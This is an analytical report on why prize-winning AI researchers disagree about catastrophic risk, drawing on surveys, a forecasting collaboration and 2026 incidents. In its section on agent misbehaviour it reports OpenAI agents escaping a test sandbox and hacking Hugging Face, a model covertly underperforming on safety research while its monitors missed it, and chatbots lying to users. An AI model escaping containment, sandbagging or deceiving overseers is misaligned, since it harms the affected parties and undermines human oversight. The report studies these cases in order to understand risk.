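Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Sutton and Pearl each describe intelligence differently. Hinton stresses the knowledge that a network stores in its connections and shares among copies of itself. Bengio thinks of intelligence as understanding the world, which does not require having goals. LeCun describes a system that predicts the results of its actions and plans towards objectives that engineers set. Sutton holds that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. Pearl thinks a machine would need causal reasoning, and probably curiosity, to match human intelligence.

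A winner's idea of intelligence is little help in guessing whether that winner fears AI, because winners with similar ideas reach different conclusions. Bengio and LeCun both think that designers can build a very intelligent system and decide separately what it should want, if anything. Yet Bengio signs warnings about extinction and LeCun isn't worried at all. Sutton and Pearl both think an intelligent machine needs some drive of its own, but Sutton is proud of what such machines may become, while Pearl imagines them keeping people as pets.

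### Four cruxes

A crux is a disputed point on which a change of mind would change the person's conclusion. Four possible cruxes run through the winners' arguments:

1. Will present methods lead to human-level AI?
2. Will capable systems seek power without anyone asking them to?
3. Can people secure control of such systems before they need it?
4. Would it be a disaster if machines replaced humans as the leading form of intelligence?

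The table gives each winner's answers as far as their public statements reveal them. "Unclear" means that the winner has taken no plain position.

| Prize-winner | Present methods enough? | Power-seeking unbidden? | Control in time? | Replacement a disaster? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | Extinction would be; rule by caring machines might not | Serious risk |
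| Bengio | Probably | Yes, with present training | Only if training changes | Yes | Serious risk |
| Pearl | No, but researchers can add what is missing | Yes, out of curiosity | Very doubtful | Yes | Grave concern, no number |
| Yao | Unclear | Unclear | Not yet | Unclear | Prohibit superintelligence for now |
| Barto | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful; he has no solution | Unclear | Caution; signed the 2023 statement |
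| LeCun | No | Only if engineers blunder | Yes | Unclear; he doesn't expect it to happen | Negligible risk |
| Sutton | No | Yes, in the long run | He opposes centralised control | No | Prepare for succession |

Hellman and Sifakis are missing because the sentence they both signed in 2023 does not commit its signatories to any of these answers. Yao has gone a little further. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) with Hinton, Bengio and 22 others, and the 2025 call he signed implies that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

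Winners' views on whether present methods can reach human-level intelligence are a poor guide to their views on catastrophe. LeCun, Sutton and Pearl all doubt that language models will reach human level, but they draw very different conclusions about the danger. The question does matter a great deal to LeCun's position, because he considers language models intrinsically unsafe and is reassured by a different design. If he became convinced that language models would get there first, he would lose that reassurance. Pearl expects trouble whichever method succeeds.

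LeCun disagrees with Hinton, Bengio and Pearl about whether intelligent machines would seek power. He also disagrees with Sutton, who expects power to go to the most intelligent and doesn't mind. A person's view on power-seeking therefore shows whether they expect machines to gain power, but not whether that alarms them.

The winners' answers to the question about control match their conclusions most closely. Except for Sutton, all the winners who doubt that people will secure control in time have signed a warning or voiced serious concern. LeCun, who is confident that they will, has done neither. Sutton differs because he doesn't think it would be dreadful for AI to replace people. If he did, his own forecast would make him one of the most pessimistic people in the debate.

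Together, the answers on control and replacement account for every row. This is limited evidence, because there are only seven rows and some of the entries are matters of judgement. The question about control also nearly restates the conclusion, since anyone who thinks people won't secure control in time already expects them to lose it. LeCun's reasons for confidence are more informative. He expects progress to be gradual, guardrails to work as designed and builders to be competent. These are beliefs about engineering and institutions more than about intelligence.

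### The same questions among other researchers

Seven people are too few to show whether such beliefs usually go together. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed similar questions to about 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's professional contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

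Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers reacted to standard arguments for catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system better at scientific and mathematical research than the best human scientists. For six of the statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

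| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
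| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view, respondents tended to think that the risks were overstated, that future systems would be tools without goals, and that people could always switch them off. In the other, the "uncontrollable agent" view, respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters also differed on whether and when they wanted AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated it 1.8.

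Safety researchers and academics were 1.64 points apart on whether people could turn off a misbehaving system, but only 0.36 apart on whether such systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves. Academics and industry respondents gave fairly similar answers to both questions. The sharper disagreement was about control, as it is among the prize-winners.

Doubt about present methods also did not reliably predict whether respondents were concerned. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, so at least half accepted the first statement without accepting the second. Pearl's combination of views is therefore common, at least when concern is measured by agreement with a mild statement.

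The two clusters fit some prize-winners but not others. Hinton and Pearl belong in the cluster that sees AI as an uncontrollable agent. LeCun shares the confidence of the "tool" cluster but rejects its central belief, because he wants AI systems to have goals and pursue them within guardrails. Bengio shares the fears of the "agent" cluster but proposes to build a tool. Sutton expects agents that nobody controls but sees no reason for alarm.

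### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well or well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which slightly understates the full results.

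Respondents who were familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew of instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term, 15% thought people could always turn a system off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

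People who already worry have more reason to read about safety, which alone would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that learning about the arguments makes people worry. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI risk changes opinions. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random, among them a warning by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. Respondents read for only five minutes, so this result can't rule out that longer education would increase concern.

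Self-selection is a larger problem. About 90% of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. Field acknowledges this and notes that sceptics may have been less inclined to take part. There were also very few safety researchers. Every average reported for them is a multiple of 1/7 (1.29 is 9/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven answered. Most of them were probably from the same fellowship.

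Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain LeCun's view, because he has argued about instrumental convergence in public with Russell and Bengio since 2019. Other researchers tested more directly whether it explains the views of less prominent sceptics, by giving two opposed groups a great deal of time to learn each other's arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer.

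The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

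The participants exchanged arguments online and met opponents on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

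Even this small movement had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report a similar result in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), from the larger 2022 tournament in which the institute recruited the sceptics. Four months of discussion there also failed to move either side much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

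The participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. This counts against Field's suggestion, at least for people willing to spend weeks on the subject. The sceptics had read the case for AI risk, questioned experts who believed it, and found it unconvincing. The size of the gap means little, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

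### Why the best cruxes closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The groups and the organisers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

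An example from the project shows why one answer can change estimates so little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average to the current estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). A sceptic who starts at 1% might find a different question, also with a 20% chance of a "yes", where a "yes" would raise their estimate to 3.37% and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. If both questions were answered "yes", the concerned participant would still put the risk almost twice as high as the sceptic would.

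The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary that this is to be expected. If two people knew of a question likely to settle their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

The groups also wanted different evidence. Questions about progress in alignment mattered most to the concerned participants, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and said they would change their minds if real systems showed the dangers that theory predicted. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities take up much of the public debate, but evidence about them would do little to change either group's views.

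Rosenberg and colleagues traced the remaining disagreement to differences in long-term expectations and general outlook. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned an 88% chance). They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

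The two groups started from different assumptions, which also appear among the prize-winners. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and LeCun likewise expects AI to improve gradually. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out when a more intelligent species such as humans arrived. Hinton similarly points out that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent. The concerned group also had more faith in arguments with several logical steps. Instrumental convergence is one such argument, and LeCun, who tends to wait for experiments, fits better with the sceptics.

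Both starting points are guesses about which kind of past experience is the best guide to something new, not theories of intelligence, and there are past examples to support each.

### Replacement and the meaning of catastrophe

The project defined catastrophe more strictly than this report does. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Billions of people living comfortably under permanent machine rule wouldn't count, though most of the prize-winners who warn about AI would consider that a loss of control. Under this definition, Sutton could have joined the sceptics while expecting machines to take over.

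A separate question shows how much the definition matters. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. Both groups expected this to happen, but the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The organisers also asked about the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes, including a collapse in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The two groups gave similar answers, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

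Unlike these sceptics, who thought catastrophe unlikely this century but fairly likely in the long run, LeCun expects engineers to keep AI under control and sets no time limit on that expectation.

Whether replacement would be bad even if people survived depends partly on whose interests count. In Field's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, with an average of 4.29 against 3.29 for academics. Sutton also thinks digital minds deserve moral consideration, and treats this as a reason to accept succession. The few safety researchers surveyed apparently saw no conflict between caring about the welfare of AIs and fearing them.

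Evidence can tell us something about what AI successors would be like, although no experiment can show whether a future without human control would be a disaster. Sutton has admitted that succession could go badly, so how AI systems behaved in 2026 matters to his position, even if his values differ from Hinton's.

### What AI proved in 2026

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859.

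This weakens one popular reason for doubting present methods. A respondent to Field's survey wrote that language models "lack depth and the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge". A proof that generations of mathematicians failed to find is new knowledge. But one proof doesn't meet Field's definition of AGI, which covers experimental sciences as well as mathematics.

The prize-winners who doubt present methods had worded their objections more carefully, and the proof doesn't directly contradict any of those objections. LeCun said in October that AI could prove theorems but that robots struggled with household chores. Sutton had accepted in 2025 that a system trained on mathematical problems has a real goal within mathematics. Pearl's test is about finding causes in raw medical records, where nobody can check an answer by logic alone. Proofs are unusually good for training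 because a computer can verify each step, and few important decisions outside mathematics can be checked that way.

The more abilities the doubters concede in defending the objection this way, the less reassuring their doubts become. A system that does outstanding research but can't load a dishwasher might still help somebody design a weapon, or do much of the work on its own successor. In 2025 LeCun himself estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 10 years away, and Hinton expects superintelligence on a similar timescale, so their disagreement about methods now changes their forecasts by only a few years.

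The adversarial collaboration suggests that the proof has changed few sceptics' minds. Both groups already expected very capable AI this century, and evidence of progress in abilities would have done little to narrow their disagreement. To change more minds, evidence would have to be about how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them.

### How AI agents misbehaved

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok". On the same day, in the same magazine, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who rejected the phrase. He said the agent had done what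 it was asked to do, and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically."

LeCun's view is close to Woodward's. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, adding that the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to hold them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

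Bengio accepts that cybersecurity and corporate responsibility matter, but he traces the agents' search for a way out to reward-based training. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so he concludes that such misbehaviour could become more severe as models grow more capable, unless companies change how they train their most advanced ones.

LeCun's description of the incident does less to refute Bengio than he seems to think. An agent can pursue the goal it was given and still use means that nobody asked for. Russell's coffee robot, from the 2019 debate with LeCun, disables a person in order to fetch the coffee. The argument from instrumental convergence has never required disobedience, so it fits well with agents that were pursuing their assignment.

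Blaming the sandbox also makes LeCun's own case harder to defend. In 2019 he told Russell that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards. Seven years later he describes the safeguards at a leading AI company as horribly designed. To remain confident, he has to believe that the builders of more powerful systems will be much more careful than today's. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named weak cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. LeCun also blames weak security but draws the opposite conclusion about the danger.

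He can fairly answer that engineers learn this way. The first failure was embarrassing and limited, people noticed it, and they can now build better sandboxes. His comparison with early jet aircraft would predict this. A single incident can't show whether the next failures will be smaller or larger.

Attempts to measure the trend have been crude. Common Dreams (2026) reports that a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found chatbots lying to users or disobeying them nearly five times as often as in October. The cases came from posts on the social network X. The count could have risen just as much without any change in the agents if five times as many people were using them, or if complaining about them had become fashionable.

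In November 2026, OpenAI reported a more careful measurement in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and didn't disclose it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

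This result is awkward for both men. The model didn't escape from anything, so a leaky sandbox can't explain it. According to OpenAI, the gap grew during reinforcement learning and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, much as Bengio would have feared. But OpenAI also found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. That looks more like reluctance on ethical grounds than a pursuit of power, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Sutton thinks some AI systems may deserve to be treated as citizens, so he might welcome a machine that objects to its work, but one that hides its objection would be a poor partner for the voluntary cooperation he wants.

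### What observation could separate the two readings?

The number of sandbox escapes can't settle whether LeCun or Bengio is right, because it depends on both how often agents try to escape and how often the sandbox fails. Suppose an older model tries to escape 10 times in 1,000 runs and succeeds 5 times. A newer model, tested in a better sandbox, tries 100 times in 1,000 runs and also succeeds 5 times. LeCun could point out that the sandbox now fails in 5% of attempts instead of 50%, and Bengio could point out that the newer model tries to escape ten times as often.

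The two readings imply different outcomes over several generations of models. If LeCun is right, companies that hire good security engineers should see escapes fall towards zero and stay there, even as their models become more capable. If Bengio is right, escape attempts should keep rising as long as the training stays the same, and some should succeed by routes the engineers didn't know existed.

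Another test is whether agents follow clear instructions. If they merely do what people ask, a clear order to stay inside the sandbox should be enough to keep them there. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* offers some support for this, reporting that one clarifying sentence ended the cheating on coding tasks. Bengio would expect such orders to fail more often in situations the developers hadn't foreseen, particularly where the agent has no reason to think anyone is checking. Testers could give models of increasing ability the same clear prohibition and a strong temptation to break it, in settings the models don't recognise as tests. Bengio would find it hard to explain a steady fall in violations as ability rises, and LeCun would find it hard to explain a steady rise.

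Even a steady rise in misbehaviour wouldn't refute all of LeCun's position. He already regards language models as unsafe, so he could say that their misbehaviour is a good reason to build his design instead. To test his design, somebody would have to build a capable system with his guardrails and see whether it plans actions that the guardrails permit but no engineer would have approved. Until then, the evidence from language models bears on his explanation of the incidents but doesn't test his main reason for confidence.

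The participants in the adversarial collaboration proposed a version of this test to be settled in 2030. The July incident answers only part of their question, which also covers whether an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A good answer requires companies to record the attempts their safeguards stopped and let outsiders see them, since the public normally hears only about successful attempts.

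## Do subfield or generation explain the split?

The winners' beliefs about control match their conclusions better than their ideas of intelligence do, but that doesn't explain where those beliefs came from. Training and age are obvious possible explanations. Several winners taught or worked with one another, so their careers allow some unusually close comparisons.

### Colleagues who disagree

After finishing his doctorate in 1987, LeCun spent about a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto. Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, and in 1998 they and two colleagues published a well-known paper on neural networks that read handwriting. In 2015 all three co-wrote a review of deep learning in *Nature*. They share a subfield, a prize and much of their technical outlook, so none of these can by itself explain why Hinton and Bengio fear catastrophe and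 LeCun doesn't.

Working on deep learning could make researchers more likely to worry about catastrophe without making all of them worry. Suppose 70% of deep-learning researchers worried, against 40% of other computer scientists. Three people picked at random would split two to one in favour of worry 44% of the time if they came from deep learning, and 29% of the time if they came from elsewhere. The split among the 2018 winners would be unsurprising in either case, so it is very weak evidence about whether the subfield has an effect.

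The three men are a better test of whether generation matters. Bengio is less than four years younger than LeCun, and both trained as engineers before moving into neural networks. Hinton is more than 12 years older than LeCun and 16 years older than Bengio. If generation explained the split, Bengio should side with LeCun, but he sides with Hinton.

Barto and Sutton are an even closer pair, but Barto signed the 2023 extinction statement and Sutton didn't. Barto supervised Sutton's doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and they published the standard textbook on reinforcement learning in 1998. In Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), Sutton recalls that they decided reinforcement learning should be a field and wrote the book to make it one.

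Sutton in turn taught David Silver, the lead researcher behind AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The Center for AI Safety lists Silver among the notable signatories of its statement. Barto signed it too, but Sutton did not. Even if reinforcement learning influenced Sutton's succession argument, working in the field did not lead his teacher or one of his best-known students to the same position.

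Barto and Sutton are weaker evidence of a deep disagreement, because Barto's other remarks are so mild that the two may differ mostly in how willing they are to sign a warning.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in early 2023, when Hinton was 75 and Bengio was about to turn 59. Their birth years, doctorates and subfields had not changed, so these cannot explain why they became alarmed when they did. At most, they could explain why the same news affected them more than it affected LeCun.

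### Nine careers compared

The table gives the early careers of the nine winners who have taken a position, from oldest to youngest. "First field" means the main subject of a winner's first degree.

| Prize-winner | Born | Doctorate | First field | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 1936 | 1965, Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn | Electrical engineering | Concerned |
| Hellman | 1945 | 1969, Stanford | Electrical engineering | Concerned |
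| Yao | 1946 | 1972, Harvard (physics); 1975, Illinois (computer science) | Physics | Concerned |
| Sifakis | 1946 | 1974, Grenoble | Electrical engineering | Concerned |
| Hinton | 1947 | 1978, Edinburgh | Experimental psychology | Concerned |
| Barto | About 1948 | 1975, Michigan | Mathematics | Concerned, mildly |
| Sutton | 1957 or 1958 | 1984, Massachusetts Amherst | Psychology | Expects succession and welcomes it |
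| LeCun | 1960 | 1987, Pierre and Marie Curie, Paris | Electrical engineering | Unconcerned |
| Bengio | 1964 | 1991, McGill | Engineering | Concerned |

There is some evidence that older winners worry more, but the youngest of the nine, Bengio, has signed more warnings than anyone else in the table. The seven concerned winners are about 11 years older on average than Sutton and LeCun, who are both among the three youngest. If age were unrelated to their views, Sutton and LeCun would both be among the three youngest 1 time in 12.

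The selection of winners for the table also exaggerates the pattern. Hellman, Yao and Sifakis, three of the four oldest, won for work outside AI and are included because they signed a warning. A sceptic of the same age would not have signed it. Among the six who won for AI, the four concerned winners, Pearl, Hinton, Barto and Bengio, have birth years spanning almost three decades.

The same problem affects comparisons between fields. The three winners from outside AI all fear catastrophe, but the way they were selected for the record made that almost inevitable, so their agreement is weak evidence that distance from the technology breeds fear. Inside AI, deep learning winners split two to one, reinforcement learning winners split one to one, and Pearl is the only winner from causal reasoning.

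Hinton and Sutton, the two winners with psychology degrees, both forecast that machines will gain power, but their attitudes to it differ. Their training could have influenced the forecast, because someone who has studied minds may find it easier to believe that a machine could have one. However, Bengio reached much the same forecast as Hinton from engineering.

Interest in the mind is also more common among the winners than their degrees suggest, and brain science has influenced people on every side of the disagreement. Pearl trained in engineering and physics and worked on computer memory, but he told Communications of the ACM that computer scientists have an advantage over psychologists because they have a machine that can emulate thought. One of his best-known methods, which lets a network of simple units reason about probabilities, drew on the psychologist David Rumelhart's account of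 how people read. Rumelhart later helped Hinton popularise the standard way of training neural networks. LeCun wrote his best-known argument against fear of AI with a neuroscientist.

A third suggestion is that scientists who remember the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew their money, learned to distrust dramatic claims. Historians usually put the first winter in the mid to late 1970s and the second in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Hinton earned his doctorate in Edinburgh during the first winter, after a critical official report in 1973 led to cuts in British AI research. Barto earned his in 1975, and Bengio earned his during the second winter. All three later signed the warning about extinction.

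Scientists who worked through those years could also have learned to distrust colleagues who say that something can't be done. For decades, most computer scientists considered neural networks a dead end, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun turned out to be right to persist. LeCun lived through the same bad years as Hinton, so the experience alone doesn't determine whether a scientist learns that lesson or learns to distrust hype.

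### A trait that fits perfectly

The decade of their doctorates does separate the two winners who reject the alarm from the others in the table, since only Sutton and LeCun earned theirs in the 1980s. Researchers who entered the field then saw a boom in commercial AI collapse just as they began their careers, and perhaps that taught them to stay calm, though this is speculation.

The match is much less impressive than it looks. Nine people form 36 possible pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2), so if exactly two winners share a trait unrelated to their opinions, the chance that those two are Sutton and LeCun is 1 in 36, or about 3%. That would be moderately strong evidence if somebody had proposed the 1980s in advance and tested no other trait.

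But nobody did, and the table makes it easy to try one trait after another. With five independent traits of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 1 − (35/36)⁵, or about 13%. With 25, it is slightly above 50%. Many accounts leave out Sifakis. For the remaining eight winners, the chance is 1 in 28 for a single trait and about 17% for five.

Sutton and LeCun also both left AT&T's research laboratories in 2002, and none of the other seven did. Leaving AT&T is not a plausible reason for their calm about extinction, yet it fits the split exactly as well as the decade of their doctorates does. The decade seems more convincing only because it is easier to think of a reason why it would matter.

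Even a real cause would be very hard to detect among nine people. Scientists often take a pattern seriously only if coincidence would produce it less than 5% of the time. A trait that matches the split perfectly meets that standard if it is the only one tested, but testing two raises the chance of a coincidental match to 5.5%. A full explanation would also have to account for why the 1980s led one man to think a takeover wouldn't happen and the other to look forward to it.

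### What thousands of researchers answered

Larger samples are less vulnerable to coincidence, though most of the scientists in them are not famous. The most detailed survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was run in October 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses, 15% of the people whose email addresses worked.

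Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

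The second question describes a narrower event than the first, since people could also destroy themselves by using AI that they fully controlled. The narrower event can't be more probable, but respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Respondents to a smaller survey in 2022 also gave it the higher figure. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

Career stage made much less difference. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. In the 2024 preprint, neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. The median extinction estimate was 5% among respondents in both universities and industry.

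Geography mattered more. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those who took them in North America or Europe, and expected machines to match people 11 years sooner. Yao, who took his first degree in Taiwan, fits the pattern, but a single case can't confirm it.

The evidence on subfield is thinner than the evidence on seniority, but it points the same way. Grace and colleagues surveyed only two machine-learning conferences in 2022, then added venues that cover AI more broadly in 2023. The added researchers held similar opinions to the original groups. Grace and colleagues also cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and the two groups' uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The superforecasters gave 0.38%, so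 estimates differed more between specialists and superforecasters than between the two groups of specialists.

### Does thinking about the danger increase concern?

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of 9%, and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave 5%. Worry may have prompted the thinking instead of the other way round, as with the similar pattern in Field's survey.

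The preprint also reports a much larger gap, with 71% of the people who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. If 71% answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but elsewhere the preprint gives the median for people who had thought more as 5%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the 71% is a poor basis for claiming that informed people are far more frightened.

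All these differences are small compared with the disagreement within each group. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If two groups of equal size differed by 5 points on average, as much as the largest gap between medians here, group membership would account for about 1% of the variation in answers. Knowing a researcher's age or subfield would therefore barely help predict whether they fear extinction.

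A survey run by researchers at University College London in summer 2024 found more variation between people with different beliefs about the future (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The researchers invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

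The University College London survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse. The two surveys seem to conflict partly because they asked about different things. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are certain to happen. The University College London survey also drew on a wider population, including scientists who only use AI and social scientists who study it.

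About half the respondents thought AI would inevitably match human abilities, and a quarter disagreed. Worry about existential risk or alignment was five times as common among those who thought it inevitable (5% against 1%). The relative gap between men and women on bias in AI was smaller, with 8% of women and 4% of men worried about it. Gender can't explain the split among the nine winners, since all of them are men. Beliefs about where AI is heading seem a better guide than personal background, although about 95% of those who thought human-level AI inevitable named some other worry.

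### The people the surveys miss

These surveys are better evidence about young scientists than about prize-winners. Half the respondents to the AI Impacts survey had worked in their area for five years or less, whereas the nine winners earned their first doctorates between 35 and 61 years ago. A finding that ten years' experience makes little difference may not hold for people with fifty years' experience.

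Eminent researchers may also be less likely to respond to surveys. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and found that those who answered had lower h-indexes than those who didn't. The h-index measures how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work.

Some senior scientists refuse to take part in surveys because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. If many senior sceptics did the same, the survey would make experienced researchers look more worried than they are.

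In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, survey leader Katja Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, so refusals like Dietterich's could have affected the result, but not by much. Her best evidence is that the median was still 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject, who had little reason to take part out of fear or irritation. This makes the overall figure more credible, but it doesn't settle whether senior researchers who refused would have answered differently from those who took part.

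AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still promising to publish the results. A newer survey suggests opinion has moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

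The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so some of the increase may not be real. If most of it is real, researchers' views have moved further in three years than we would expect from any gap between older and younger researchers in the 2023 data.

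## Do ties to industry explain the split?

Age and subfield don't reliably predict which scientists fear AI, and the prize-winners rarely cite either against each other. They do argue about money and loyalty. Critics of the technology companies say that researchers on company payrolls play down the danger. Sutton and LeCun say that people who spread fear profit from it or belong to a movement with an agenda.

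### Who has paid the winners

The table lists the main employers, companies and funders of the nine winners who have taken a position. Little is public about the shares they own.

| Prize-winner | Main employers | Companies and funders |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | University of Toronto; Google, 2013 to May 2023 | Sold his start-up DNNresearch to Google in 2013; invested in Cohere, a Toronto maker of language models |
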